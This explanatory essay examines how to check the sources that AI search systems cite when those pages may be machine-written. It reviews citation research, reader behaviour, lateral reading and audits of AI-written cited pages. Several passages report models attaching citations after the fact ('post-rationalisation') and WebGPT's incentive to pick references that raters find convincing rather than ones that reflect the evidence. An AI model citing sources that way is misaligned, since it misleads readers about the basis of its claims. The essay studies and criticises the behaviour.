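# Checking the sources an AI cites when those sources may be machine-written

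## What is checking a citation supposed to establish?

An AI search system is a chatbot or search engine that retrieves web pages and writes an answer citing them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all do this when web search is on. The citations are links, usually at the end of a sentence or paragraph. To check a citation, a reader opens the link and sees whether the page supports the claim next to it.

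Checking a citation assumes that the cited page is evidence from outside the model. This was safe while people wrote nearly everything on the web. Some of the pages that AI search systems cite are now machine-written sources, meaning that a language model (an AI that generates text) produced all or most of the text, whether or not a person edited it. A reader who opens such a page may be comparing a model's answer with the output of another model, or of the same one. Whether that comparison is useful depends on what the reader hoped to learn, and people tend to treat several different goals as one.

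### From a question to a cited answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, captured the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it writes an answer. In the two settings they studied most closely, they asked ChatGPT the same 80 questions 20 times each. The data show that the model first rewrites the user's question into search queries. A search tool then returns candidate pages with snippets of their text. Finally, the model writes the answer and picks some of the candidates to cite. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick setting, answers averaged 1.45 queries, about 23 candidate pages and 6.5 citations. In a smaller sample from GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, the averages were 11.8 queries over 3.2 rounds of searching, about 74 candidates and 7.8 citations.

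Users see little of this. GPT-5.5 Instant did not search for the user's exact words in any run, and it searched only in English in about 70% of its runs on Chinese questions. On average, 44.5% of the pages it retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, so two people who ask the same question may well end up checking different pages.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed commercial questions through the search engines' programming interfaces and found that ChatGPT's own search had retrieved every page it cited. But in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand, no page supported the mention. The model also wrote brands it had learned about in training into its search queries. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, so the 46% may not carry over to larger ones. A cited answer mixes what the search returned with what the model had already learned,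 and the link does not show which parts came from the search.

### Citations as a tool of oversight

Researchers first asked models for references to make the models' answers easier for people to judge. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions, using people's judgments of which of two answers was better. Few raters can tell whether a paragraph on an unfamiliar subject is accurate, and independent research would have been difficult and subjective. So the model had to provide references. It used a text-only browser to search Bing, follow links and copy extracts, then wrote its answer from those extracts, and the raters saw both. The raters judged how well the references supported the claims instead of whether the claims were true. Nakano and colleagues considered support much easier to define and to judge than truth.

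The results are old now, but they were good for their time. Raters preferred the best model's answers over those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and over the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a model, DeepMind's GopherCite, that simplified the rater's job further. GopherCite read pages from Google Search and gave a quotation with each answer, and a constraint on its output ensured that the quotation matched the page word for word. Raters decided whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. Answers met both criteria for 80% of a set of short factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. When the system could decline the third of questions it was least sure of, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. Both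 models are long obsolete, but the argument for them still applies to links in a chatbot's answer, because someone who cannot judge a claim directly can at least judge it against a page.

Both teams acknowledged what this leaves out. WebGPT was rewarded for raters' approval, which gave it an incentive to choose references that raters would find convincing, whether or not they reflected the evidence fairly. Nakano and colleagues expected this problem to get worse with more capable models. They also worried that citations would make answers look authoritative and lead people to over-rely on them, and they warned that a model with wider access to the web could create a reference of its own. Their procedure asked raters to judge how trustworthy each reference was, and it counted a claim as supported only if a reliable reference or common knowledge backed it. But the training used only the final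 overall preference, so a rater's doubts about a source affected the model only if they changed that rating.

Menick and colleagues found a more dramatic example of this limit when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22.4% truthful. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they could see such answers weren't literally true but still rated them supported and plausible. Menick and colleagues also point out that if no page denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, GopherCite has nothing to quote in support of the true answer. The gap between supported and truthful answers is presumably smaller for ordinary questions, since TruthfulQA's are designed to elicit false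 answers. But GopherCite also had no defence against unreliable pages, because it worked from whatever Google returned. Its designers saw no easy fix, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list of approved sites could cover every claim.

### Five questions about a link

"Supported" was carrying too much in both projects. Five separate questions apply to any citation:

- Does the source exist?
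- Does it support the claim? Support means that the page really contains what the answer attributes to it.
- Did the model use it? A citation has faithfulness if the model drew its claim from the source and did not attach the source afterwards.
- Is it reliable? Reliability is how likely the source's statements are to be true.
- Is it independent? Independence means that the statement derives neither from the model whose answer the reader is checking nor from another source that the reader has already counted.

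Opening a cited page shows whether it exists. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, recall *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious rulings from an AI system. Such inventions are fairly easy to catch. A participant in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how people judge chatbot answers, had encountered links to websites that didn't exist and links to "fake websites", which do exist and are harder to deal with.

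A reader can also check support by looking at the page. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) put "According to this page" in front of the claim and ask whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. If a page says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released his first solo album in November 1968, then "According to this page, Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes. The test's great merit is that a reader needs only the page and some common knowledge to run it, but that is also why the Red Bull answer passes. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source to other measures.

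A reader cannot tell from a cited page whether the model used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can write that sentence from memory and then look for a retrieved page that agrees. The resulting link is correct, and identical to the one it would give if it had taken the fact from the page. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

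Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with tighter controls on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took four words from the model's own answer, added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead. Citations moved like this for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Versions of the model with extra training that rewarded correct answers did no better. The rates measure how easily a few matching words can move a citation,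 which isn't quite the same as how often everyday citations are unfaithful. A careful reader would also catch the Joker citation, because the episode summary doesn't support the claim, but would find nothing wrong with the Berlin citation.

Judging whether a source is reliable takes more than inspecting it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) usefully distinguishes verification from testimony. Anyone who can follow an argument can verify it, so it doesn't matter who made it. A statement the reader can't test is testimony, and its weight depends on the speaker's expertise and motives. Readers can verify that a page contains a sentence, but for most medical or technical claims, most of them have to rely on testimony to judge whether the sentence is true.

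Readers look for signs of who is behind a source. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* mentioned news organisations, government websites, academic papers and a reputation built up over years. Readers also judge by appearance. In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site’s Credibility?*, a 2002 study in which 2,684 people each assessed two live websites, participants commented most often on the site's design (46.1% of comments). Official advice relies on outward signs too. NCCIH's *Know the Science*, a US government guide to online health information, recommends sites where an editorial board or named experts have reviewed the content. A dishonest site can display all of these signs as well.

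In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had five experts review answers about the European Union from an Icelandic public AI service before its launch. The researchers considered fabricated references a receding problem and wanted to know whether the real ones deserved trust. The experts flagged at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 reviewed answers that drew on web search (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant, even though the system had been instructed to favour reputable sites. An answer's fluency and its fit to the question did not indicate whether its sources were sound.

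Independence is the hardest to see, and readers mostly infer it by counting sources. One participant in *When Should I Trust This?* wanted "three different places, three different sources", but if two of those places copied the third, the reader has only one source. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) traced citations back to their "evidence roots", the origins of the evidence on the cited pages. Of 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a check for correctness, 33.2% cited several web addresses with the same root. A reader would have seen several site names and assumed several origins. The same problem can arise when the sources are AI systems. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), three AI agents that share a model family or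 a collection of documents may provide much less independent information than a reader would expect from three separate messages.

### The same claim on two pages

Suppose someone asks an AI search system whether they can take iron tablets with nelvaprin, a heart drug invented for this example. The answer is to leave four hours between the two, and it includes a link.

Suppose the link leads to a hospital's page. The page opens, so it exists. It advises patients to leave four hours between nelvaprin and iron, so it supports the claim. The reader can't tell whether the figure came from this page or from the model's training, but that hardly matters here, because the hospital's advice is equally good either way. The reader judges the page's reliability by the hospital's name, the web address, the tidy layout and a line at the foot that names a pharmacist as reviewer. These signs are indirect,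 but they happen to be right, because the pharmacist did check the advice against the drug's trial data. The page is also independent of the model, because the figure goes back to measurements in patients. A second hospital's page copied from this one would add no further evidence.

Now suppose the link leads to the "patient library" of a clinic that doesn't exist. The site's owner had a language model write several thousand articles on drug interactions and published them unread, in a layout copied from hospital websites, with a reviewer's name and photograph. The page opens and contains the same sentence, word for word, so it supports the AI's claim exactly as well as before. The citation may even be faithful, if the AI read the page and repeated its figure, but a system that follows its source closely will also repeat the source's mistakes. The reader sees the same signs of reliability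 and draws the same conclusion, though this time no pharmacist checked the article. The four-hour figure may still be correct, since language models get plenty of such things right, but nothing visible on the page would help the reader tell.

If the page was written by the model that wrote the answer, or by a closely related one, it also isn't independent evidence. The answering model would quite possibly have given the same figure without searching. It would also be unusually likely to accept a mistake on the page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already lean towards, and a page by a related model is a likely place to find such an error.

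## Do readers open cited sources, and does it help them?

Real readers seldom open cited links, unlike the imaginary reader who asked about nelvaprin and iron. A citation makes many of them trust an answer more, whether or not they open it.

### How often people click

The best-known figures come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 distinct Google searches produced an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google places above its results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked a cited source on 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page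 with a summary (26% against 16%). Questions and long searches produce summaries more often, so the two kinds of page come from different searches. The gaps remained when the researchers adjusted for this and for each person's habits, though an observational study can't show that the summaries caused them.

The 1% figure is approximate because Pew didn't see the summaries that its panel saw. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, researchers repeated the searches in April and checked whether the next page each person had visited matched one of the first three links in the new summary. This method missed clicks on a fourth source or on one that had since dropped out of the summary, but it also counted clicks on ordinary search results when the same link appeared in the summary. The error would have to be large for clicking on cited sources to be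 common.

Google disputed the study in a statement published by Search Engine Journal, calling the methodology flawed and the set of searches "skewed" and "not representative of Search traffic". EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise* reports that Google later said total clicks from its search engine to websites had held steady over the year and that more of them were "quality clicks", where the user doesn't immediately go back. The study covered 900 Americans in one month, which is a small sample of Google's traffic. But Google's figures don't contradict the study's 1% figure, because total clicks could hold steady while hardly anyone opened the sources in a summary.

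The largest set of records for chatbots is in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which reconstructed 409,133 ChatGPT sessions on US desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People went on to an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another site.

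Many of those sessions involved no web search and so had no citations to check, which means people open citations somewhat more often than 5.4% of the time when there are any. But people also follow links to use a tool or buy something, so not every visit was a check. The rate was highest when people were also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%). It was among the lowest when they were browsing reference sites, where one might expect the most fact-checking.

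Even people asked to evaluate an answer don't click its references much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. The students' satisfaction still mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are far too few for precise rates, but a larger experiment found a similar pattern.

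In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) had 394 people use a Perplexity model to research a short essay on a controversial policy. They told participants to find credible and accurate information, and varied how the chatbot displayed its sources. When cards with each source's title, site name and a snippet were in full view, people hovered over them about 25 times each, compared with four or five times when the cards were hidden until needed. Depending on the design, people clicked on sources between 0.32 and 0.85 times each over at least four rounds of conversation. Clicks were lowest when hovering over a citation showed a preview, so people may have read the preview instead of opening the page.

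Previews can help. In a similar experiment with 372 people, *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) placed the source cards in a sidebar next to the sentences they supported. As the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar scored higher than the others on an automated assessment of critical thinking. People may also check citations more often as they gain experience with a tool. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from Asta, an AI research assistant that shows an extract from a paper when the user clicks its citation. The rate of these clicks rose by 27% between a user's first query and their fourth. However, Asta draws on a library of scientific papers, and readers can learn much less from an extract from an unknown website.

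AI research agents, which search the web at length and write cited reports, don't open most of the pages they cite. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 5 retrieved the full page for 1.1–3.5% of its cited links, depending on the set of questions, and Opus 5.5 did so for 0.2–2.3%. Of two models that use OpenAI's search tool, Luna did so for 9–19% and Sol for 16–30%. An unopened page may still have contributed to the report, because search tools also return text from the pages they find, but the researchers couldn't see how much of this text the Anthropic models received. A reader who opens one of these links may well see more of the page than the agent did.

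### What citations do to trust

Even if readers rarely open citations, the links could still be a useful signal, as long as only good citations raised trust. Two randomised experiments tested this.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked a representative sample of 4,927 US adults to rate the accuracy, completeness and trustworthiness of AI-generated answers to questions on subjects such as vaccine schedules, gun control and inflation. Some participants saw answers with reference links, which were either valid or broken, invalid or made up. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and the faulty links did so as much as the valid ones. The effect was stronger among less educated people. It also varied by subject, and was statistically significant for three of the nine questions, but not for those on vaccines, healthcare or climate change.

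Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links drawn at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation accounted for most of the increase. After adjustment for demographics, relevant citations added about 0.39 points, compared with about 0.13 for random ones.

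Bad links reduced trust somewhat here but not in Li and Aral's experiment, probably because the faults were easier to see here. In this interface, a reader who moved the mouse over a citation saw its web address, and an address from someone else's question often looks out of place. Ding and colleagues counted that movement as checking, and readers did it for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Even a glance at the address can therefore expose a link to the wrong subject, but it would not reveal that an article on the right subject was machine-written.

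In this experiment, the researchers ran each finished answer through Google and attached the top results as the relevant links. Even these citations were therefore unfaithful, since the chatbot hadn't used them to reach its answers, but they still produced the full increase in trust.

People choosing between real systems show the same preference. On Search Arena, a public website, users put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and vote for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates from pairwise votes how much each feature of an answer changes its odds of winning, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

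For about 800 of the conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each claim with the page cited for it. One step up on the scale for supporting citations went with about 34% better odds of winning (a log-odds coefficient of 0.29), and one step up for irrelevant citations with about 31% better odds (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning. These are correlations, and users also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. Still, if voters had been reading the cited pages, irrelevant pages would probably have counted for much less than supporting ones.

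### Leaving the page to judge it

Readers who open a link still have to decide whether to believe the page. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, a 2019 paper by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University, describes how professional fact-checkers do this. Wineburg and McGrew watched ten historians with doctorates, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates assess live websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site and read it closely, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new browser tabs to find out who was behind it, a method called lateral reading. They reached better-founded conclusions in much less time.

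In one task, fact-checkers and students compared articles from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main US professional body for children's doctors, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that split from it in a dispute over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while most of the students chose the College. Searching for the College's name would have alerted the students to its background, which they could not have learned from the page's design.

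Lateral reading can be taught, at least in the short term. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial across an urban school district in which teachers gave 271 high-school students six 50-minute lessons. These students' ability to judge online sources improved significantly more than that of 228 students in ordinary classes. *Improving College Students' Fact-Checking Strategies Through Lateral Reading Instruction* (Brodsky and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 college students who took a fact-checking curriculum with 94 who took the usual civics course. Students who took the curriculum were more likely afterwards to read laterally and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy. Both studies compared matched classes instead of assigning individual students at random, so some of the difference may come from the classes themselves.

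Motivation matters as well as skill. *Lateral Reading and Monetary Incentives to Spot Disinformation About Science* (Panizza et al., 2022) describes two online experiments with 5,387 people. Paying people for correct answers and showing them a pop-up with fact-checkers' tips both led them to use the techniques more. Payment, which chatbot users don't get for checking links, improved accuracy overall, but the pop-up helped only when people didn't already know the source.

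All of this research came out before ChatGPT, when writing a convincing website took a person some effort. A language model can now produce nearly everything that the historians and students relied on: fluent prose, a serious "About us" page, staff biographies and a reference list. A logo and domain name take little extra effort, and lookalike news sites model theirs on those of real newspapers.

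A site's owner can't so easily produce a record elsewhere, such as old press coverage, an entry in a professional register or criticism from people with no connection to the site. Lateral reading depends on that record, so it should hold up better than close reading. But an owner with a language model can build ten more sites that mention the first. The search for the site's name may also return an AI summary, and a reader who stops there is again trusting a model. Many honest small websites have no outside record, so finding none doesn't show that a site is unreliable. Lateral reading also identifies the publisher but not the writer. A well-known company can publish unreviewed machine-written articles under its own name, and a search for that name will show no sign of a problem.

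### Can readers tell that a model wrote the page?

Most people can't recognise machine-written text, so they can't rely on spotting it to know when to be careful. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked people to distinguish stories, news articles and recipes by GPT-3 from ones people had written. Untrained readers did no better than chance, and brief training raised accuracy to 55% at best. In six experiments with 4,600 people for *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman found that participants couldn't pick out machine-written personal profiles either. Participants took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, and the researchers used those cues to make a model's text seem more human than text by real people.

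People who often use language models for their own writing are far better at recognising machine-written text. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer paid readers to classify 300 non-fiction articles as human- or machine-written and explain their decisions. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, a better result than most of the detection software tested. These readers did well even when the researchers had a model paraphrase the text or try to make it sound human. They noticed words that models use often, and subtler features such as formality and a lack of originality.

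We shouldn't expect this of an ordinary citation check. The readers in the 2025 study knew that some of the articles were machine-written and looked for the signs, and five of them voted on each article. Someone who follows a link about a drug interaction is alone and looking for a number. The signs also change as models change, and the models in the study are now well behind the best.

### Checks that mislead

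Most of the remedies in this research, such as better displays, previews and payment, are meant to get people to check sources they would otherwise skip. They would help a lot with irrelevant or broken citations, because anyone who looks can see those faults. They help much less when people do check a source and the check misleads them.

Someone who opens the invented clinic's page on nelvaprin will probably be more confident than someone who ignores the link, but will have no better evidence. For that reader, a clearer link or a larger preview would only make the false confirmation easier to reach. Searching for the clinic's name might reveal that it doesn't exist, but that takes a few minutes and a reason to be suspicious, and the page is designed to avoid raising suspicion.

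## How many of the pages that AI systems cite are machine-written?

AI search systems quite often cite machine-written pages like the invented clinic's. In the most detailed audit so far, *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) judged about 16% of the cited pages they could read to be machine-written. The true share is probably somewhat higher. All such figures depend on AI-text detectors, classifiers that estimate from the text alone whether a model wrote it. They also depend heavily on which pages the researchers counted, as estimates for the web as a whole show.

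### The web as a whole

Published estimates run from 10% to about 50%. The lowest comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026). They took random samples of English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web about once a month. They ran 490,000 pages through Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that a model had written or edited the text.

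Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT. Of the pages with a publication date after its release in November 2022, 35% showed the same signs. But only 10–15% of pages have a date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology for the essay, and these aren't a random subset. They probably overrepresent blogs and news sites, which usually date what they publish.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) got the same figure from a different archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran the longest paragraph of each through a commercial version of the Pangram detector. By mid-2025, it classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

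The match is partly a coincidence, because Pew's 35% is an average over everything dated since ChatGPT's release, while the other figure is for pages that were new in 2025. Both studies also depend on Pangram's technology. Pangram gave Dolezal and colleagues a research grant, though they say they applied for it only after choosing the detector based on their own tests.

The highest estimate is in Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from 2026. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines and chatbots. It counted only dated English articles and list-style posts of at least 100 words, and averaged the results of three commercial detectors. In the first quarter of 2026, 49.9% of new articles were primarily AI-generated, and the share had stayed near 50% for more than a year. Companies mass-produce articles to win search traffic,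 which would explain why the share is higher than among new pages in general. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that human and AI writing are also hard to separate, since a person may use AI to outline, draft or edit an article. Graphite counts an article as AI-generated if a detector attributes most of it to AI, even if a person helped write it.

The newest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), also makes the most careful attempt to correct for detectors' mistakes. It analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English.

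That 33% is more than three times Pew's 10%, although both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram and their latest samples are a month apart. Pew didn't correct for machine-written text that the detector missed, but this explains little of the gap. At the error rates the two teams measured, a correction would raise Pew's figure to only about 13%.

The choice of pages probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as login and navigation pages, which removed 42% of the pages in the archive. Even if none of the excluded pages were machine-written, 33% of the rest would still be roughly 19% of the total. Some of the remaining gap may come from the text given to the detector. Pew used the archive's plain-text copies, which usually keep menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues stripped these out first. The two teams also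 set the detector's cut-off differently.

Visokay and colleagues found that the share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year before 2025. A rising share is compatible with Graphite's plateau, because if half of all new articles are machine-written, the machine-written share of everything online will keep rising until it reaches half too. But a plateau can't explain why the rise has sped up, so the extra growth probably comes from pages other than dated articles.

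Nearly four-fifths of the increase since December 2021 came from sites that few important sites link to, such as those of small businesses, clubs and individuals. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group had machine-written or machine-edited text, compared with 11.6% in the most-linked group, a few hundred sites such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The share was about 6% on both .gov and .edu sites and 29.5% on .com sites. A search system that favoured well-known institutions would therefore cite far fewer machine-written pages than one that drew evenly on the whole web.

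### Content farms and newspapers

He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, looked for sites with hardly any human writing, rather than single machine-written pages on otherwise human sites. They took 15 pages of continuous prose from each site, scored them with the open detector Binoculars, and classified the site from the spread of scores. A detector that is often wrong about single pages can be reliable about a whole site, because its correct results outnumber its mistakes. The method wrongly flagged about 0.12% of sites from 2014 and missed about 2% of sites the researchers had generated.

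By this measure, 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022. The researchers also searched Bing with 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and about two-thirds of the questions had at least one such site in the top 20 results. They consider these figures lower bounds because open detectors miss text by the newest models.

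This is the closest we have to a count of content farms, the websites that publish large volumes of cheap text to attract traffic or influence. Some mostly machine-written sites aren't content farms, such as one a roofer made with an AI website builder. Still, many of the machine-written sites share an owner. They are also less likely than other sites to offer subscriptions or otherwise try to keep their visitors. They seem to make their money from people who visit once, so visitors from a search result or a chatbot's citation would suit them.

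By 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had listed 2,089 news websites that were AI-generated and didn't disclose it, according to a tracker that Allaham and Diakopoulos cite. The list includes only sites that someone has found, so the count is a minimum and can't be used to work out what share of all news sites are AI-generated.

Ordinary newspapers use language models too. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, checked 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. Roughly 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly at small local outlets, according to Visokay and colleagues. Two of the researchers on that study also wrote the technical report on Pangram's detector. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked through 200 of the cited pages that Pangram had flagged and found no mention of AI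 use on any of them.

### An audit of four AI search systems

Allaham and Diakopoulos, of Northwestern University, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot 712 questions that people had already asked AI systems. The 257 questions on health and 175 on politics came from Search Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous systems. The other 280, on the environment, came from users of a climate chatbot, mostly in France. All were in English, and the researchers excluded any that were only about countries other than the United States. They used a script to enter each question on the systems' own websites, because answers from programming interfaces can differ from what users see.

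About 91% of the 2,848 answers had citations, to a total of 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of these (72.9%). The rest included PDFs, images, videos and pages that had disappeared or would not load. Pangram rated 2,916 of the readable pages "Highly Likely AI" and another 140 "Likely AI". These 3,056 pages make up 16.0% of the readable pages, or 11.6% of all the cited pages if none of the unreadable ones was machine-written. The researchers did not count another 283 pages rated "Possibly AI" as machine-written, because that rating could mean either that a human co-wrote the page or that the result was uncertain.

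Of the 6,258 sites with readable pages, 1,754 had at least one flagged page, and two-thirds of these had exactly one. Pangram flagged every readable page from some sites, including all 62 from iere.org, an environmental site, all 41 from biologyinsights.com, and all 28 from factually.co, a self-described "AI-powered research tool". A list of blocked sites could remove pages like these, but it would do little about flagged pages from sites that had only one.

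Citing a well-known site offers some protection against machine-written pages, but how much depends on the site. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages, few enough that detector errors could account for them. It also flagged 44 of 1,078 pages from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The audit lists PubMed Central as a government site, but the flagged pages are researchers' papers, not official advice. The share was much higher for the *Times of India*, where Pangram flagged 35 of 78 pages.

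The audit's shares by system and topic need recounting, because some printed percentages don't match the printed counts. Two tables also swap the totals for Gemini and Perplexity, 5,168 and 5,636, and the larger total appears once as 5,637. The denominators include unreadable pages, which makes the shares too low. The last column of this table shows what the shares would be if the overall readable rate, 72.9%, applied to every row.

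| | Flagged pages | All cited pages | Printed share | Recomputed share | Estimated share of readable pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1,614 | 6,007 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 37% |
| Gemini | 782 | 5,168 or 5,636 | 14.7% | 15.1% or 13.9% | 19–21% |
| Perplexity | 472 | 5,636 or 5,168 | 9.4% | 8.4% or 9.1% | 11–13% |
| ChatGPT | 765 | 10,453 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 10% |
| Health | 1,408 | 8,640 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 22% |
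| Environment | 1,633 | 12,252 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 18% |
| Politics | 592 | 5,375 | 11.1% | 11.0% | 15% |

Copilot had by far the highest share of flagged pages and by far the most per question, at 2.3. ChatGPT's share was low, but it cited nearly 15 pages per question, of which an average of about 1.1 were flagged, the same as for Gemini. Perplexity had the fewest, at 0.7. Among the topics, health had the highest share, although the environment ranks highest in the paper's introduction.

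The last column is probably a little high. The four systems' rows add up to 3,633 flagged pages, 577 more than the 3,056 distinct flagged pages, presumably because a page that two systems cited counts twice. But the rows' totals for all cited pages exceed the number of distinct pages by only about 1,000. If both figures were right, machine-written pages would make up more than half of the overlap between systems, which is hard to believe because the systems probably share many Wikipedia articles too. A counting error seems more likely, so differences of a few points between rows don't mean much.

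### Google's AI Overviews and other counts

Other studies of cited pages give figures between 4% and 18%, and most come from companies with something to sell. *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, by Madeleine Lambert of Originality.ai, covers Google's AI Overviews for 29,000 queries about health, finance, law and politics. The study used Originality.ai's own AI-text detector, which the company sells. The detector flagged 10.4% of the cited pages as AI-generated and couldn't classify 15.2%, mostly because they had too little text or the link was broken. Excluding those unclassified pages, the share is about 12%.

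More than half of the citations in that study led to pages outside Google's top 100 ordinary results. The detector flagged 12.8% of these pages as machine-written, compared with 7.7% of the cited pages in the top 100. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper, describes a similar pattern. AI Overviews cited machine-written pages more often than human-written ones even at the same search rank, and most of the difference came from pages outside the retrieved results. Both studies examined AI Overviews using the same kind of question from the same collection of Bing queries, so they may well share data, and it would be unwise to count them as two confirmations.

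Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers ChatGPT and Perplexity, using about 1,000 questions in ten categories such as food, travel and technology. It counted only articles and list-style posts, and found that 18% of those each system cited were machine-written, compared with 14% of those on the first two pages of Google's results in June 2025. AI-generated articles make up about half of new articles, so Graphite concludes that they perform badly in search. But search systems also cite articles from before ChatGPT, so a fairer comparison would be with the machine-written share of all articles online, which must be lower than half. Graphite is an agency that sells advice on how to appear in search results and AI answers, so it has a stake in the question, but no obvious reason to prefer either result.

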